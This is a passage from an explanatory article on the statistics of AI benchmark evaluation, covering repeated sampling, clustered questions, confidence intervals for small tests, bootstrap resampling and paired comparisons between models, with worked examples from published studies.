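For non-reasoning models, Miller offers a better way to remove answer variance. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct option as the score. A reasoning model's probability of giving each option depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the evaluator has to sample answers instead.

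### What evaluators do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on competition mathematics problems, and eight times on a larger mathematics test. It uses each provider's default temperature. Its charts show the mean plus or minus one standard error, a range about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

Epoch AI reports 55% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 3 points. With 16 answers to each of 198 questions, answer variance alone could contribute at most 0.9 of a point to the standard error, so the reported 3 points must include question variance. Anthropic had published 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings, and more runs would not have closed it.

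The testing firm Artificial Analysis repeats small tests and runs large ones once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For reasoning models it sets the temperature to 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. Academic researchers sometimes repeat tests far more times. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) collected 32 answers to each of the 30 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

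| Evaluator | Test | Questions | Answers to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Artificial Analysis | FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 132 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis | CritPt v2, hard subset (science) | 40 | 5 |
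| Epoch AI | GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 16 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | AIME (mathematics) | 30 | 32 |

Repeating the small tests makes sense, because no further questions exist and even benchmark accuracy would be uncertain with so few answers. But the small number of questions still limits how precisely the tests can estimate generalized accuracy. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions estimate it no more precisely than one answer to each of 85 questions would. Gkountouras and colleagues account for this by resampling the questions when they calculate their uncertainty.

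### When questions share a source

So far we have treated each question as a separate draw from the population. But many tests contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so a tenth question about the same passage usually provides less information than a first question about a new passage.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures how alike the scores within a cluster are. It is 0 if questions from one source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same score. Suppose that each score has variance v and that a cluster has m questions. The variance of the cluster's total is then m variances of v plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρv. Dividing by what the total would be without the covariances gives the *design effect*,

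1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Clustering multiplies the variance of the mean score by this factor. With ten questions per source and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 100 questions provide about as much information as 27 unrelated ones.

Repeated answers to one question are also a cluster, so an evaluator can't pool all the answers as if they were independent. In Miller's example, ρ between answers to the same question is 1/3. With four answers to each question, the design effect is 2, and the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √2. On the LeetCode problems, the median ρ was 0.74. At that value, pooling five runs should make the interval for generalized accuracy too narrow by a factor of 1.99, and Zhou and colleagues measured 2.05. For benchmark accuracy, the same pooled interval was too wide by a factor of 1.96. In their simulations, pooled intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained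 the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which don't require a separate estimate of ρ. For every pair of questions within a cluster, the analyst multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall mean. The analyst then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. Questions that tend to be right or wrong together have positive products, which increase the standard error.

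The size of the correction depends on the test. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on three of them:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error, relative to the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

DROP and RACE-H both ask several questions about each passage. On DROP, the 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 unrelated ones, but RACE-H needed almost no correction, so the evaluator has to measure the effect for each test. The correction applies when estimating generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test samples. If only the test's own questions matter, their passages are fixed too, and sharing a passage adds no sampling error.

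### A hundred problems from ten templates

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters, and small evaluations may have only a handful. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the statistician Guang Qiu measured how much having few clusters matters and tested whether an evaluator can predict the effect.

Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered the problems. Qiu then simulated four kinds of evaluation, 1,000 times each. Every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 answers to each problem and the same mix of difficulty. The four kinds differed only in the number of templates the problems came from.

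| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four cases, so an evaluator could not have told from its width that it missed the target half the time with ten templates. The last column uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole templates from the test, with replacement, and recalculates the score. The bootstrap improved coverage a great deal, but ten templates were too few for it to reach 95%.

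A pilot on other questions gave a ρ of 0.74, so two variants of one template were nearly interchangeable. The design effect then predicts that using ten templates instead of 100 multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. The measured factor on questions outside the pilot was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template evaluations used much of the available pool, so their results varied less from one evaluation to the next. The standard correction for a limited pool raised the prediction to 3.49.

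Shared code repositories mattered much less. Qiu analysed 129 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories, and found a typical ρ of only about 0.04. For an evaluation of 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because it changed the mix of tasks.

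With a single repository, the bootstrap interval's coverage was zero because every resample contained the same repository. Information about how sources differ has to come from outside such a test. On SWE-bench, it is available because other developers have published their results task by task. Qiu used ten randomly chosen sets of results to predict how concentration would affect the other 119. The predictions were within 3% of the median effect whenever the tasks came from at least two repositories, and predictions from three sets were almost as accurate. However, they apply to a typical system, and ρ varied considerably between systems.

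An evaluator can also use the outside estimate of ρ after the test by multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic evaluations and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Coverage reached only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. Qiu suggests that either the pilot estimated ρ very poorly for this measure, with values from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions it included, or the simple design effect omits something that matters more for pass@16. A larger pilot raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, which supports the first explanation but doesn't confirm it. Qiu advises labeling such intervals as uncalibrated.

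On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it is worthwhile only if the evaluator reuses the estimate. The pilot's predictions were off by between −38% and +20% with six source questions, but the errors mostly stayed within about 16% with 15 or more. Variants of one original question must not appear in both the pilot and the data used to check it. Qiu initially made this mistake, which made the correction for pass@16 look better than it was.

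A high ρ doesn't prove that a shared source is responsible. On MATH-500, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. Results varied widely between evaluations that took all their problems from a few of these groups, but only because the mix of subjects and levels changed. Keeping the mix constant removed this wide variation. An evaluator should therefore hold the mix constant first, then estimate ρ for the sources that still vary.

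These results call for caution with tests such as AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' overall index. Its 91 office tasks come from four business scenarios, and models attempt each task once. The 91 tasks would provide about as much information as 50 unrelated ones if ρ were as low as SWE-bench's, but only as much as about five if it were as high as GSM-Symbolic's. These figures only indicate the possible range, because AA-Briefcase scores are ratings from graded comparisons rather than pass rates.

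### A plan for $9,000

Suppose a company has $9,000 to measure how well a reasoning model solves the kind of programming problems the company faces. Writing and checking a new problem costs $20, and each answer from the model costs 50 cents.

The first step is a pilot that collects three answers to each of 50 existing problems. It costs another $75 and gives rough estimates of the two variances. Suppose they match the values Zhou and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1, a question variance of 0.088 and a mean answer variance of 0.048.

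The budget buys n problems with K answers to each, where n(20 + 0.5K) = 9,000. Putting that n into the variance formula for generalized accuracy and minimising over K gives the rule that Zhou and colleagues use:

best K = √[(answer variance × cost of a question) / (question variance × cost of an answer)].

Here the result is 4.7, or about five answers to each problem.

| Answers to each problem | Problems the budget buys | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
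|---|---|---|
| 1 | 439 | 1.75 points |
| 2 | 428 | 1.61 points |
| 5 | 400 | 1.56 points |
| 10 | 360 | 1.60 points |
| 20 | 300 | 1.73 points |

The company would buy 400 problems and 2,000 answers. Precision changes so little near the optimum that a rough pilot is good enough, and even twice the best number of answers lowers precision only slightly. If answers cost $10 each, as they might for a long agent task, the rule would give a K of about 1, and the company should spend the money on problems.

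The sources matter more than the exact K. Suppose the success probabilities of problems from the same codebase have a correlation ρ of 0.3. If 400 problems each come from a different codebase, the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 3.1 points. It widens to plus or minus 4.1 points with four problems from each of 100 codebases, and to plus or minus 5.7 with ten from each of 40. In the last case, the 400 problems give about as much precision as 116 unrelated ones. The company should therefore use as many codebases as it can before writing several problems for any one of them, and draw them from the code it actually maintains.

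If an evaluator cared only about these 400 problems, the same 2,000 answers would give an interval of plus or minus 1 point, regardless of the problems' sources. Either way, the evaluator should record each answer's result and the problem's source, because those records can replace the pilot study for the next model.

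## How should an interval be computed when the test is small?

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. According to the theorem, the average of many independent scores varies around its true value in roughly a bell curve (a normal distribution). Statisticians therefore call the range a normal-approximation interval, or normal interval for short. If a model answers each of n questions once, and p̂ is the share it gets right, the interval is

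p̂ ± 1.96 √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n].

If the model gets 30 out of 30 right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. This excludes a true accuracy of 95%, even though a model that accurate gets 30 out of 30 about 21% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with a larger number, as some small-sample methods do, doesn't help, because the standard error it multiplies is still zero.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed intervals from the normal approximation for published results on a 20-question test of tool use and on 15 problems from a mathematics competition. Some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

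### Three intervals for right-or-wrong answers

The *Wilson interval*, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, differs from the normal interval only in computing the variance at each possible true accuracy rather than at the observed score (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). For each possible accuracy p, the evaluator calculates the standard error the test would have if p were correct, and includes p in the interval if the observed score is within 1.96 of these standard errors of p.

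Take the 30 out of 30 again. If the true accuracy were 95%, the standard error would be 4.0 points, and 1.96 of those is 7.8 points. The observed 100% is only 5 points away, so 95% stays in the interval. At 85% the allowance is 12.8 points and the gap is 15, so 85% is out. The two are equal at 88.6%, and the interval runs from there to 100%. In general, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

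Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that the interval's centre is a weighted average of the observed score and one half. It equals the score the model would have if the evaluator added about four imaginary answers, half of them right. These added answers move the centre a lot when the test has 30 real answers, but hardly at all when it has 3,000.

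The *Clopper–Pearson interval* (1934) uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of right answers instead of a bell-curve approximation. If k out of n answers are right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which the probability of k or more right answers is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. For 30 out of 30, the lower limit solves p³⁰ = 0.025, which gives 88.4%, and the upper limit is 100%. Under the binomial assumptions, the interval's coverage is at least 95% for every n and every true accuracy. It is usually higher because the number of right answers must be a whole number and the method errs toward a wider interval.

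The *Beta-posterior interval* is Bayesian, so it requires a prior. The common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the test. After k right and n − k wrong answers, the posterior is

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The prior has the effect of one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. Clopper–Pearson limits come from nearly the same distributions. Its lower limit is the 2.5th percentile after removing the imaginary right answer, and its upper limit is the 97.5th percentile after removing the imaginary wrong one, which makes it slightly wider at both ends. A method called Bayes@N applies similar updating to repeated answers.

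| Method | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 49 of 50 | Coverage with 50 questions if true accuracy is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.1% to 67.9% | 100% to 100% | 94.1% to 101.9% | 64% |
| Wilson | 33.2% to 66.8% | 88.6% to 100% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92% |
| Beta posterior | 33.1% to 66.9% | 88.8% to 99.9% | 89.6% to 99.5% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 31.3% to 68.7% | 88.4% to 100% | 89.4% to 99.9% | 98% |

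When accuracy is in the middle of the scale, the choice of method hardly matters, even with 30 questions. When accuracy is near 100%, the last three methods still agree closely, but the normal interval is badly off. The last column follows from the binomial distribution. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 questions right 36% of the time, and each time the normal interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy.

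Wilson and Beta intervals don't reach 95% in that column either. Their coverage averages close to 95% across possible accuracies but falls below that at some of them. In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval's worst coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true value of 95%. Wilson is a sensible default, and Clopper–Pearson suits an evaluator who must guarantee the error rate, such as one certifying that a model meets a legal threshold. Anglin prefers a fourth option, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the normal formula. It has good coverage and is easy to compute by hand, but its upper limit can exceed 100%. For 30 out of 30 it is 102%, which the evaluator has to cut off at 100%.

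All these formulas assume that the answers are independent and that each has the same chance of being right. This holds when a model answers each of n randomly drawn questions once, and the shared chance is then its generalized accuracy. It also holds for thirty answers to one question, but the interval then describes only that question. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, sampled 30 responses per condition and reported a Wilson interval of 0.886 to 1.000 whenever all 30 showed a given behaviour. Every response was about the same short story, and the study warns against using the intervals to draw conclusions about other scenarios.

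### GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50

The 49 out of 50 in the table comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and gave them to five AI agents. A world expert could do most of the calculations in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the company's Codex software with web search and code execution, got 49 final answers right. The normal interval for this score extends to an impossible 102%, while Wilson's runs from about 90% to 99.6%.

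At best, that interval describes further problems that the same organisers and contributors would have gathered in the same way, attempted with the same tools. It can't describe all of theoretical physics because of how the problems were chosen. The organisers asked experts they knew for hard problems with unpublished answers that were checkable and difficult to guess. Contributors commonly adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. Some fields supply such problems more readily than others, and the organisers advised contributors to publish important open problems instead of submitting them. However, the organisers kept problems that AI could solve, so the collection avoids the bias that comes from discarding whatever a model gets right.

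The interval also doesn't describe the model's accuracy on these particular 50 problems. That depends on how much its answers vary between attempts, and each agent attempted the set only once, which Chandra and colleagues ask readers to keep in mind. The problems weren't fully independent either. Several in electronic structure theory were linked, and another model, GLM 5.3, made an early sign error that spoiled its answers across the set.

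The Wilson interval also doesn't account for grading errors. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then checked with the contributors and found subtle errors in the human solutions. The model's answers matched the corrected solutions. If three such answers had stayed marked wrong, the score would have been 92%, with a Wilson interval of 81% to 97%. None of the five agents solved the one problem the model still failed, and its intended solution depends on a loose reading of the prompt. Excluding that problem, the score would be 49 out of 49 and the interval 93% to 100%.

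### How badly does the normal interval do in simulations?

In a simulation, the analyst sets the true accuracy and can count how often an interval contains it. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated right-or-wrong answers to 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then computed intervals by several methods at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

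Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated coverage at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true accuracy more often than stated, and normal intervals contained it less often, especially on the smallest tests. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should.

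Bowyer and colleagues call the normal interval's poor calibration "a fairly catastrophic failure". That description is fair for three or ten questions but strong for 100, where coverage falls short by an average of 2.5 points. The shortfall depends heavily on the true accuracy, however. With 100 questions, the binomial distribution gives the normal interval 94% coverage if the true accuracy is 50%, but 87% if it is 98%. Such high accuracy is common because leading models now score near the top of many tests.

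The comparison also favours the Beta interval because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When the prior matches in this way, a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with accuracies clustered around high, middling or low values, while keeping the uniform prior. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small tests, though less so as the number of questions grew. This loss of precision from an overly vague prior is a milder fault than false certainty.

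The normal interval also performed poorly in other simulations. When the true value was 95%, Anglin found that the interval covered it 66% of the time with 20 observations and 40% with ten. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied AI agents that operate phone apps, where evaluators often make just three attempts at each task. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, so three attempts usually gave identical results and a normal interval with no width. The normal interval covered a task's true success rate 25% of the time, compared with roughly 95% for Wilson's.

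### Miller's case for the normal interval

Miller recommends the normal interval for language model tests in general. The central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, provided there are many questions, so the same formula works for partial credit and right-or-wrong answers. Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals work only for right-or-wrong answers. The normal interval also extends easily to clusters of questions and to differences between models.

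When questions can earn partial credit, the evaluator should compute the standard error from the standard deviation of the question scores. Meta's Llama 3 report computed its standard errors from p̂(1 − p̂) even for fractional scores. These vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average, so Miller judged some of the report's intervals too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They accept that the normal interval works with thousands of questions, and object to using it for tests with fewer than "a few hundred". Miller endorses it only when the number of questions is large, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the normal interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and Wilson's is 77.4% to 82.4%, a difference too small to affect any decision.

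Between about 100 and 1,000 questions, whether the normal interval is adequate depends on the score. Bowyer and colleagues reasonably decline to name a cutoff, because the normal approximation needs a fair number of both right and wrong answers, and even a large test of a nearly perfect model may yield few wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% gets 1,000 out of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and the normal interval then has zero width, just as with 30 questions. For right-or-wrong answers, evaluators may as well use Wilson's interval at every size, since it takes no extra work and nearly matches the normal interval where the latter is accurate.

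### Clusters and pairs

Better formulas such as the Wilson interval still assume that answers are independent, so they don't correct for dependence. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) ran repeated trials that shared a prompt and a game. Intervals that accounted for this dependence were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions by drawing each cluster's success probability from a Beta distribution around the model's overall accuracy, with a random spread. The median correlation within a cluster works out to about 0.6, so the simulation is more like tests built from templates than those built from code repositories. On small tests, both the ordinary normal interval and the one with clustered standard errors missed the true accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian interval based on a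 clustered model had about the right coverage at every test size. As before, the Bayesian method assumed the same kind of process that generated the data, but it also did well when the true accuracies came from a different distribution.

They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered tests. Anglin has since tested one, which adjusts the number of questions before applying Wilson's formula. The evaluator divides the number of questions by the design effect, then multiplies the result by (1.96/t)² to account for having few clusters. Here t is the 95% multiplier from Student's t-distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one.

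In the earlier example, 100 questions, ten from each of ten sources, were worth only 27 unrelated ones. The second step reduces the 27 to about 20. If the model scores 80%, the Wilson interval is 71% to 87% without the adjustment and 59% to 92% with it. In Anglin's simulations, which had about 30 texts from each person, an unadjusted interval covered the true value only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, the adjustment raised coverage to about 95%.

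The results were similar for paired data, in which two models answer the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose results were usually positively correlated and computed intervals for the difference in accuracy. All the non-Bayesian intervals they tried had poor coverage on small tests. But when the two true accuracies were equal, the normal interval for paired data did about as well as the Bayesian one. It fell behind as the gap in accuracy grew, though evaluators most need a reliable interval when two models are hard to tell apart.

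### Resampling when there are several answers to each question

The bootstrap, which Qiu applied to whole templates, resamples the test results with replacement thousands of times and computes a score each time. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these scores form the 95% interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. It is useful when the test samples several answers to each question, as long as the evaluator resamples the right units.

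In the two-level version, the evaluator draws n questions with replacement. For each question drawn, the evaluator draws K answers with replacement from the K that the model gave. Both the questions and the answers vary between simulated tests, so the interval describes generalized accuracy.

An evaluator who resamples only the answers keeps the same questions in every simulated test, so the interval reflects only answer variance and describes benchmark accuracy. D'Oro and colleagues tested how well such an interval describes tasks in general, using simulations based on their phone-app test. Resampling only the attempts gave 17% coverage. Also resampling the conditions of each task, such as the app's data and visual style, raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%. They chose not to resample the apps, so even the full interval applies only to new tasks in the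 same 15 apps.

The second level of resampling isn't always needed. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, resamples only the prompts and keeps all the answers to each one. Variation in the answers already affects the spread of the question averages, so resampling the answers too counts some of that variation twice. For 30 questions with three answers each and evenly spread success probabilities, the one-level bootstrap gives the correct standard error of about 6.8 points, while the two-level bootstrap gives 7.7. With 16 answers each, the figures are 5.6 and 5.9.

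Anglin also found that the two-level version gave intervals that were too wide when clusters had about three members. With about 30 members per cluster, the two-level version was more accurate than the one-level version, because the one-level intervals were too narrow when there were few clusters.

Resampling only the answers has the opposite bias when K is small, because a few answers show less spread than the model's answers have overall. This multiplies the standard error by √[(K − 1)/K], making it 18% too small with three answers per question and 29% too small with two. The formula for benchmark accuracy avoids this by dividing by K − 1 when it estimates the variance of each question's answers.

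No version of the bootstrap can produce a result that the data don't contain, so after 30 right answers out of 30, every resampled test is also perfect and the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests, bootstrap intervals covered the true value about as poorly as normal intervals, even with 10,000 resamples. To fix this, Anglin adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before resampling. With ten observations and a true value of 95%, the plain bootstrap interval contained that value 38% of the time, and the amended interval contained it roughly 95% of the time. For clustered data, Anglin adds one imaginary cluster containing a right and a wrong answer, which means one imaginary question in a test with repeated answers.

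### Error bars that show one standard error

A reader of a published chart also has to check what the error bars represent. Epoch AI's charts use one-standard-error bars, which contain the true accuracy about 68% of the time if the normal approximation holds. Epoch AI's score of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond has a bar from 52% to 58%, but the 95% interval is about 49% to 61%.

Miller recommends printing the standard error with each score. A reader who sees 65.5% (0.7%) and mistakes the 0.7 for the margin of a 95% interval will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

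Doubling a one-standard-error bar doesn't work for scores near 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 49 out of 50, the bar would run from 96% to 100%, and doubling it would put the upper end at 102%, above the maximum score. If each question is answered once and marked right or wrong, a reader can instead calculate the Wilson interval from the score and the number of questions. For repeated answers or partial credit, the reader also needs the results for each question.

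## When do scores show that one model is better than another?

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 questions once. A gets 350 right (70%) and B gets 335 (67%). Their separate 95% intervals, 66% to 74% and 63% to 71%, overlap so much that they give little evidence that A is better. But these intervals leave out which questions each model got right, which the evaluator also knows.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
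|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| A wrong | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 335 | 165 | 500 |

The models got the same result on 435 questions, so A's lead of 15 comes entirely from the other 65.

### Removing the shared difficulty

A *paired comparison* uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Here the difference is +1 on 40 questions, −1 on 25 and 0 on the rest. The mean is 15/500, or 3 points. The mean squared difference is 65/500, or 0.13, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.129. The standard error of the gap is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is −0.1 to 6.1 points.

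If each model had answered a different set of 500 questions, the evaluator would have to add the two models' variances, 0.210 and 0.221. The standard error would be 2.9 points and the interval −2.8 to 8.8. The two calculations differ by a covariance:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance measures how much the models tend to be right on the same questions. Both were right on 62% of the questions. Two unrelated models with the same scores would both be right on only 46.9% (0.70 × 0.67). The covariance is therefore 0.62 − 0.469 = 0.151, and subtracting it twice from 0.431 gives 0.129 again.

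The two models' scores are correlated because both models find some questions easy and others hard. On any given question, chance variation in one model's answer is unrelated to chance variation in the other's, as Miller notes, so the correlation can come only from their success probabilities. A hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap roughly unchanged. Pairing requires no extra model calls. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation alongside the scores.

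Miller illustrates the benefit with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval (programming) and 2.7 on MGSM (mathematics), but trails by 2.5 on MATH. Only Galleon's lead on MATH has a paired interval that excludes zero (1.2 to 3.8 points), even though Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks. MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has only 164. MGSM has 2,500, but they are translations of 250 problems, so Miller uses clustered standard errors for its paired differences.

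### An exact test

For right-or-wrong answers, an evaluator can avoid the normal approximation by using McNemar's exact test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, describes the steps. The evaluator discards the questions on which both models got the same result. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is like a fair coin toss, so the evaluator calculates the probability that 65 fair tosses would split 40 to 25 or more unevenly, in either direction. This probability is the *p-value*, here about 0.08. Researchers conventionally call a difference *statistically significant* if p is below 0.05, so A's lead is not significant.

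The p-value isn't the probability that the models are equally good. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis can directly give the probability that one model is better. With a uniform prior on A's win rate when the models disagree, the 40–25 split gives A about a 97% chance of being better. A buyer should therefore choose A if the models cost the same, but a developer who wants to announce an improvement should test further.

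A significant result can also depend on only a few questions. If two models disagree on six questions and the same one wins all six, p is 0.03, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 5,000. If one of those wins came from an error in the answer key, the corrected split would be 5 to 1 and p would be 0.22. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a study based on medical examination questions, used the exact test and warned of this weakness.

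### How many questions would settle it?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists. If A's true lead is 3 points and the models disagree on 13% of questions, a 500-question test will give a significant result only 46% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Miller gives the number of questions needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference) / (gap)².

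The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. For the example, n is 7.85 × 0.129/0.03², or about 1,130 questions. Without pairing, each model would need about 3,760 questions. Small leads take many more questions to confirm because the formula divides by the square of the gap. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a 1-point lead would take about 10,200.

When the models answer each question K times, the variance in the formula becomes

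(question variance of the difference) + (answer variance of A + answer variance of B)/K.

In Miller's worked example, both models' success probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller puts the question variance of the difference at 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The variance should be 1/12 (two variances of 1/12 minus twice a covariance of 1/24), which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The example also assumes no answer variance, which is unrealistic for a reasoning model. With answer variance included, the requirement is about 3,630 questions if each model answers each question once, and about 1,020 if each answers ten times. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore about right with ten answers per question from each model, but 1,000 is too few with one.

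For a published test, the evaluator can instead calculate the smallest gap that the test would detect with 80% power. Under the same assumptions, a test with 198 questions, such as GPQA Diamond, could detect a gap as small as 12.9 points with one answer per question, or 6.8 points with ten.

### Wang's 100,000 pairs

Wang's study, first released in December 2025 and later revised, measured how much the differences between real models vary. Wang compared every pair of models, more than 100,000 pairs, using question-level results from many tests. The SWE-bench Verified data came from the public leaderboard, with one answer per task. For MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers to each question from each model.

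On most tests, the variance of the difference between two similarly accurate models' scores was close to the variance of one model's score, m(1 − m), where m is its accuracy. The beta distribution that fitted the models' success probabilities explains why, because under it question variance and answer variance are each half of m(1 − m). If two models have the same success probability on every question, subtracting one score from the other cancels the question variance, and the two answer variances add up to m(1 − m).

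Readers who have only published scores can use this rule. For a model scoring 70% on 500 questions, it gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for a gap, compared with 2.9 from the unpaired formula. It also suggests that the example of A and B was optimistic, because real models with these scores would typically disagree on about 21% of questions, not 13%. Detecting a 3-point lead would then take about 1,830 questions.

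The rule can fail on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, because the variance there is closer to that of unrelated models. Wang didn't adjust for clusters, and all the data came from tests that grade correctness.

In the paired differences, answer variance usually exceeded question variance, at least at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. Repeating answers therefore helps more in a comparison than in a single score. Repetition can't reduce question variance, but that variance mostly cancels between two similar models, and repetition can reduce most of what remains.

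Wang illustrates the combined effect for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions.

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

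The last column shows the observed gap needed for significance. A true gap of that size would produce a significant result only about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be about 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

Developers often publish only the data required for the first row. Wang notes that one set of results in Meta's Llama 3 report has unpaired 95% intervals of about ±7 points. By that method, two scores must differ by about 10 points to be distinguishable, and many of the scores in that set are closer together than that.

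Averaging can help more when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and diverged. On SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison with one answer per task found a gap of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five successive snapshots of each run raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging helps less at lower temperatures. On CRUXEval, a programming test, most of the variance came from differences between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and from differences between questions at 0.2, although the total hardly changed.

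### Overlapping intervals don't show equality

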